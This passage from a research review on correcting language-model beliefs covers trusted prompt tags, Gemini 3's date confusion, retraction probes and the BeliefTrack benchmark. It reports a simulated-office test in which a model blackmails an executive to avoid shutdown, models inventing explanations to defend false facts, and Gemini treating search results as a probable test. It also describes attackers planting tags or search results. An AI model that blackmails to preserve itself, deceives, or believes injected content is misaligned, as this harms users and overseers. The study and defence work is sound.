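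At the end of the tag, the original model averaged 0.534 such words for false facts and 0.007 for true ones. After prompt-conditioned SDF, the averages were 0.013 for false facts and 0.010 for true ones. By this measure, the tagged falsehood looked like an implanted belief, since an ordinary SDF model scored 0.006 on its own implanted fact but 0.324 on facts implanted in other models.

Another test used a standard set of false statements and placed each one in the system prompt, either inside the tag or on its own:

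| Model | Inside the tag | Without the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.46 | 1.74 |
| Trained with the tag | 0.00 to 0.01 | 0.31 to 0.34 |

The tag clearly affected the trained models' readings, but even without it their readings were much lower than the original model's. Training had evidently made them less likely to flag false statements anywhere in the system prompt. A mismatch between the lens and the new weights is unlikely to explain this, because the results were similar when the researchers fitted a new lens to each trained model.

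The original model's readings are consistent with work on role-play. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) found that prompting a model to play a character such as Aristotle changes its statements but has little effect on what it represents as true. The tag-trained models went further. Still, a low reading does not guarantee a firm belief. Before reinforcement learning, the readings were unrelated to which facts survived push-back. Afterwards, facts with higher readings were less likely to survive.

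#### Facts and goals in the tag

Sutradhar and Roger also compared the tag with other channels in a simulated office, where a model working as an email assistant learns that an executive who is having an affair is about to shut it down. They counted how often a 27-billion-parameter model that had completed both stages of training used the affair to blackmail the executive. It did so in 8 of 120 runs with a statement that the situation was real in the tag, 13 with the statement in the system prompt, 20 with it in the user's message, and 13 with no such statement. These differences are too small to favour any channel.

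Giving the model a goal had a clearer effect. Telling it in the system prompt to put practical results above ethical concerns raised the number of runs with blackmail from 11 of 60 to 23. Stating the same goal in the tag, as a fact about the assistant, produced 14. The evidence is slight, because this was the only one of four goals that increased blackmail, but it suggests that a channel can convey facts well without having much influence over what the model does.

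#### Using the tag for true corrections

The main results come from models with seven or eight billion weights, and larger models may more easily detect that a tagged fact contradicts their existing knowledge. The 27-billion-weight model, when trained on 1,000 and 4,000 facts, acted on new facts in about 90% of responses, but at most 20% of responses did so without crediting the prompt.

This is a poor result for a safety test that needs a sincere false belief, but it may be a good one for a correction. A shop assistant that answers "According to the current policy notice, you have 14 days" has used the right figure and told the customer where to check it. The belief rate counts that answer as a failure, and the reinforcement learning stage trains the model not to give it. A developer correcting a model would need to measure whether it applies the new fact in all its work, including tasks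 like the refund program, and treat citing the source as neutral or beneficial.

The experiments also don't show how well the tag would correct outdated beliefs, because the tested facts were false. A true update might fit better with the model's other knowledge, or it might contradict a large amount of older text.

### When the trusted channel is wrong

If an operator mistypes the return period as 41 days, nothing in the training of a model taught to believe the tag would lead it to treat the error differently from a real update. The model may also defend the mistake. When an OLMo 2 model trained with the tag was asked to reconcile the Seattle claim with a company history that places Apple's beginnings in Cupertino in 1976, it invented a 2006 rebranding to explain the confusion. In another sample response, a trained model called the true account outdated. A customer who tries to correct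 the assistant may therefore meet the same resistance the tag was meant to overcome.

Attackers could exploit such a tag if they could write in it. The software can reduce this risk by accepting the tag only in the system prompt and deleting copies from user messages and web pages. Anthropic's prompt for Opus 5 handles a related problem by warning the model that users can add tagged text and present it as Anthropic's. Deleting the copies is safer because it does not depend on the model's judgement. But neither measure helps if the operator's own database is wrong. The lens readings also suggest that training made models less critical of untagged statements in the system prompt.

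Search tools create a similar risk even for models without special training. A false search result persuaded Slocum's original model about as readily as a true one persuaded the fine-tuned models. The instruction hierarchy offers little protection, because a model that ignores every command on a web page can still believe the page when it gives the wrong return period. Schuster's results suggest that an attacker could make up for a weak source by repeating the claim.

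Sutradhar and Roger regard their method as a research tool, not something for deployed models. Adapting it for corrections would probably mean reversing part of the reward, so that the model acts on the tagged fact and names its source. The training would also need examples in which strong evidence contradicts the tag and the model follows the evidence.

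## Corrections that change the answer but not the belief

In experiments by Slocum's group, search results corrected implanted beliefs better than any other channel. But a model can answer correctly from a search result while treating that result as fiction, as Google's Gemini 3 did with the date. Its belief that the year was 2024 came from ordinary training and was not implanted by a researcher.

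### The year according to Gemini 3

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, tried Gemini 3 on November 17, 2025, the day before its release. According to the news site BusinessGhana, the model's pretraining data ended in 2024, and it would not accept the date Karpathy gave it. In his account, quoted in *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, he showed the model articles and images from 2025, and it insisted they were all fake. It claimed that real Wikipedia entries were AI-generated and cited tiny details in image thumbnails as proof.

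Karpathy then realised that he had forgotten to turn on the search tool. Once he turned it on, Gemini 3 searched the web and accepted the date. It confirmed headlines that he had already shown it, including the delay of the game *Grand Theft Auto VI*, and apologised for "gaslighting" him.

Some of the evidence was the same before and after, so the channel it came through may have made the difference. But the search also returned new material, and Karpathy was not running a controlled test. He reports the model's replies but not its reasoning, so we know that its answer changed but not how it interpreted the search results.

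*Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026), a blog post from February 12, includes some of that missing reasoning. Its author asked Gemini 3 Pro about current events and copied parts of the reasoning it displayed. When asked who led the US Department of War, Gemini correctly named Pete Hegseth. But its reasoning had treated the news reports as suspicious because they were from 2026 and mentioned a second Trump term: "That screams alternate reality or satire to me."

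Another question concerned the US vice president hosting an episode of *The Charlie Kirk Show*. Gemini classified the search results as "almost certainly simulated" and the situation as probably a test. It then planned to answer as if the results described current reality, adding a disclaimer only if necessary. A reader who saw only the answer might have concluded that the search had corrected the model's belief.

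The blog's author reports that Gemini nearly always reached a reasonable answer, though it used a lot of time and tokens on these scenarios. The approach is riskier when the search results are incomplete. When asked for the most surprising events of 2026 so far, Gemini treated the question as a request for a forecast written as current news. A model that does this could report a planned event as having happened.

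Users of Google's developer forum describe such mistakes in practical work. In *Can't get AI studio to think today is NOT the future*, the model treats the date in a user's 2026 log as a bug. In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, Google's coding tool suggests references for a website, but none of the links work. When the user challenges it, its response gives reasons for treating 2026 as the future. Each is a single user's report, and neither identifies the exact model version.

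An earlier thread, *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* (2025), shows the model admitting a mistake but keeping the wrong year. On April 3, 2025, a user questioned Gemini's remark that 2025 was far in the future. Gemini replied "You are absolutely right!" and explained that April 2025 was only about a year away. When the user then stated the date, the model's reasoning attributed the discrepancy to a typo, a test or a badly set clock. It answered that the date was April 3, 2024, according to an "internal system clock", which language models do not have.

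### Why Gemini doubted the date

The simplest explanation is the training cutoff. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* cites pretraining data that ended in 2024 and the lack of an internet connection. This explains the model's first guess, but not why it rejected genuine articles. The cutoff might also have contributed to that. If pretraining data ends in 2024, any text in it about 2026 is a forecast, fiction or a mistake, so a model could learn to treat later dates as signs of an imagined setting.

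Gemini's reasoning suggests that it suspected a test, but this suspicion could be a result of the outdated belief rather than its cause. If a model is sure it is 2024, a test is one of the few available explanations for a document from 2026. In its reasoning about surprising events, Gemini also considered a miscalibrated clock and a request for predictions, so it had not settled on a test.

Some users have suggested that training against manipulation is responsible, since a model trained to resist prompt injections might become more likely to reject any surprising text. Karpathy's case gives this only weak support, because Gemini 3 rejected articles from a user but accepted web pages, where attackers can also plant text. Karpathy guessed instead that he was using an early version with an outdated system prompt. If that prompt gave an old date, the model was partly following its operator.

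None of these explanations is established, but Google DeepMind researchers have learned more about where in training the behaviour arises. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail* describes "date confusion" as a trait of Gemini models that have had only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The team measured it with 800 prompts that asked for summaries of documents from 2026.

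The researchers fine-tuned copies of the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on the same 10,000 requests, changing only the responses. Date confusion persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the responses, but not when they came from OLMo's training data or from two other companies' models. All the copies shared the same pretraining data, so the cutoff alone cannot explain the confusion. Reinforcement learning is not necessary for it, which fits the broader conclusion in Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* that most such traits in Gemini come from pretraining and supervised tuning together.

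Requests that mentioned dates had the strongest effect. Using Gemini's responses for only these requests, roughly 5 to 10% of the total, was enough to produce date confusion, and replacing them with OLMo's responses removed it. But deleting those examples had almost no effect. Google DeepMind interprets this to mean that date confusion is consistent with the rest of Gemini's behaviour, so it returns when nothing in the training data contradicts it. A developer would therefore need examples of a model handling recent dates properly to correct the trait.

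The results do not show why Gemini's responses contained the confusion. Perhaps an earlier model wrote some of them and sincerely treated later dates as being in the future, but that is a guess.

The behaviour persisted from Gemini 3 Pro into Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored higher for date confusion than the copy of Flash trained on its responses. These tests do not cover the newer models Google has released since. The problem also occurs outside Gemini. In a reader's quick comparison, Google's open Gemma models doubted dates, but not much more than Alibaba's Qwen did.

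### When models withdraw their own answers

Gemini's displayed reasoning shows a gap between belief and answer, but it may be incomplete. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes*, looked for evidence in the activations of models that had given a wrong answer. They studied retraction, which they define as a model immediately acknowledging its own mistake without being asked to check its answer. The study concerned facts from pretraining, and no user corrected the models.

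One set of questions asked for a person who met two conditions, such as a politician born in New York City. The other asked for a child of a named parent, where the child was famous and the parent was not. If a model answered "Hillary Clinton" to the question about New York City, the researchers asked it separately where she was born. They kept a wrong answer only if the model's replies to such separate questions contradicted it, so the model had the knowledge to recognise the mistake. They then gave the model the original question followed by the wrong answer and let it continue.

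| Model | Wrong answers retracted, two conditions | Wrong answers retracted, famous children |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.2% | 2.9% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 13.2% | 1.5% |

When the models retracted an answer, that answer was wrong in 77 to 99% of cases. They could identify mistakes but rarely did so unprompted.

To find out why, Yang and Jia trained probes on correct and incorrect answers to unrelated quiz questions. They applied the probes to the activations just after the model's answer and treated the output as a measure of the model's belief. This measure was poor at separating right answers from wrong ones but much better at predicting which answers the model would retract. A general measure of uncertainty was far worse at predicting retractions. A model could thus give one birthplace for a politician when asked directly, yet have activations that fitted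 a different one just after naming that politician in an answer.

The researchers then steered the models at the last token of the answer, using a vector that pointed from incorrect quiz answers to correct ones. Subtracting the vector, which shifted the model's representation of the answer toward incorrect, raised retractions to over 70% of all answers. Adding it reduced them to almost zero. This is good evidence that the direction influences retraction, but not that subtracting the vector makes a model more accurate, because many of the retracted answers were correct.

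Part of the effect came from whether the model kept writing. Without steering, Llama stopped directly after its answer in 74% of the two-condition cases, so it had no chance to retract it. Steering towards disbelief cut this to 0.2%, and the model often went on to mention the person's birthplace or profession. To test whether longer responses explained the whole effect, Yang and Jia added the word "is" after the answer, so that Llama had to continue. Llama then retracted 57% of the wrong answers without steering and 97% with steering towards disbelief, so steering did more than lengthen the responses.

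They also copied parts of the steered model's attention into an unsteered one. Copying the attention weights, which determine how much the model reads from each earlier token, raised retractions only from 57% to 59%. Copying the value vectors, which carry the information it reads, raised retractions to 98%. Steering seems to work mainly by changing how the model represents the answer it has just given.

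Fine-tuning changed the same signal. After Yang and Jia trained Llama to follow right answers with "is the correct answer" and wrong ones with "is not the correct answer", it retracted 85% of the wrong answers in one set and 90% in the other. The old probes separated right answers from wrong ones better than before, and the old steering vector still worked. Because the training and test questions were of the same kind, these figures may not carry over to other mistakes.

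The study suggests testing a correction by checking what the model does when nobody is questioning it. If the model finds the old value in its own work and retracts it, that is better evidence of a changed belief than if it agrees with a user's objection.

### Beliefs that form during a conversation

A correction also has to last. *When Should Models Change Their Minds* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduced BeliefTrack, a test of whether models revise their beliefs when the evidence changes and keep them when it doesn't. These beliefs arise within the conversation, and the prompt supplies all the evidence and every possible answer, so the model never has to give up a belief from fine-tuning or pretraining.

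In one task, the model gets a list of possible rules for three numbers and sees examples labelled yes or no. After each example, it must name every rule that is still possible. In the other task, it gets a list of possible faults in an electrical circuit and must name every fault that fits the instrument readings so far. A program works out the correct set at each turn, so the scoring is exact.

Suppose the possible rules are that the numbers ascend, that their sum is over 10, and that they span at most 5. The example (3, 8, 1) is first labeled "no". Its sum is 12, so this label rules out the sum rule and leaves the other two. Later, a correction changes the label to "yes", which fits only the sum rule. To update correctly, the model has to bring back the sum rule and drop the other two.

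The next example, (4, 5, 6), is labeled "yes" and also fits the second rule, so the answer should stay the same. A model that changes it has failed to hold a belief. If someone then claims with great authority that the numbers must ascend, but offers no new example, the answer should again stay the same. If this remark turns a model's correct answer into a wrong one, the model has failed to isolate its belief from noise.

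Xu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3.5-9B. The smaller model failed 97 to 99% of the items on every measure. The larger one did better, as the first row of the table shows. The researchers then tried adding a prompt that explained how to track beliefs, and using reinforcement learning on one task at a time.

| Qwen3.5-9B, share of items failed | Rules: hold | Rules: update | Rules: isolate | Circuits: hold | Circuits: update | Circuits: isolate |
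|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 47.0% | 60.0% | 83.7% | 43.2% | 62.7% | 95.4% |
| Belief-tracking prompt | 49.0% | 69.0% | 81.4% | 47.4% | 63.5% | 81.4% |
| Trained on rules | 6.0% | 8.0% | 18.6% | 20.0% | 21.4% | 34.9% |
| Trained on circuits | 31.0% | 34.0% | 41.9% | 12.1% | 15.9% | 16.3% |

Each item was run three times and counted as a failure if any run failed. If the runs were independent, a model that fails 20% of the time on every item would fail about 49% of the items (1 − 0.8³). The figures therefore exaggerate how often a single conversation goes wrong, but they still allow a comparison between methods.

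The reward for reinforcement learning was the overlap between the model's set Ŝ and the correct set S*,

R = |Ŝ ∩ S*| / |Ŝ ∪ S*|.

If only the second rule is possible and the model's answer also includes the first, the answer scores 1/2. Across both models and tasks, this training reduced failures by an average of 70.9%. Training on one task helped with the other, and it helped models ignore noise even though the training examples contained none. Scores on standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge hardly changed.

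The original models more often failed to hold a belief as redundant examples accumulated, and more often failed to update it when the correction came long after the mistaken evidence. Xu and colleagues also asked models to rank the possible answers at various points. An answer restored by a correction often stayed low in the ranking. At other times, the model ranked the right answer first but left it out of the set it gave, so its responses to two questions about the same belief were inconsistent.

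In BeliefTrack, the prompt defines what counts as evidence, which makes that part of the task easier than it is with real corrections. Claims of authority caused the most failures from noise. The model should ignore them in these puzzles, but in ordinary conversation a textbook's authority is a good reason to change an answer. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained to filter out too much could stop responding to legitimate feedback. It is also unclear whether the training that produced their gains would help a model give up a belief already in its weights.

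### A test of adoption

Together, these results suggest four ways to check whether a model has adopted a correction or only agreed with it. For example, a user might tell the 450°F cake model from earlier that the standard temperature is 350°F and supply a page from a baking textbook.

| Check | Request or observation | Sign of the old belief | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | "What temperature do I need for a cake?" | 450°F | The model may have copied the number |
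| Indirect task | "My oven starts at 70°F and gains 20°F a minute. When can the cake go in?" | 19 minutes | It may be playing along with the user |
| Later turn | After a long exchange about something else, "Write baking instructions for the school fair." | 450°F | It may relapse after a longer gap |
| Reasoning trace | What the model writes before it answers | "In this user's scenario, cakes bake at 350°F" | The trace may omit what affected the answer |

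In the indirect task, heating from 70°F to 350°F takes 14 minutes, and heating to 450°F takes 19. A model that can only repeat "350°F" will answer 19 minutes. A wrong answer could also be an arithmetic mistake, so it helps to include a version that states the target temperature.

The later request should give the model a reason to leave any imagined scenario. Instructions for a school fair will reach people who never saw the conversation, so a model that was only going along with the user's correction may return to 450°F. A model that adopted the correction and then relapsed could also return to 450°F. Asking for the same instructions immediately after the correction helps to distinguish the two, since a model that relapses should get them right at first. Because distance mattered in BeliefTrack, the tester should try several gaps between the correction and the later request, and include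 irrelevant pressure to change the answer in some of them.

Each check needs its own copy of the conversation, because if the model answers the direct question first, its "350°F" becomes part of the prompt and may help it with the other tasks. The tester should also run every request without the correction to confirm that the model gives the old answer, and should repeat each request several times.

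The reasoning trace is useful mainly when it reveals disbelief. Gemini's answer about the Department of War would have passed the direct question, and only its reasoning showed that it doubted the source. For the cake model, "The textbook gives 350°F, so I was wrong" suggests that the belief changed, even though the remark credits the prompt, while "I'll go along with 350°F" suggests that it didn't. A trace with neither kind of remark is weak evidence, because training can teach a model to leave such remarks out, as Sutradhar and Roger's reward for not naming the source did.

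Some products hide the reasoning, and many models produce none. The tester then has to rely on the other three checks and should vary the later request more. A cake model that treats 350°F as part of a scenario may write the school's instructions correctly and still set a real oven to 450°F.
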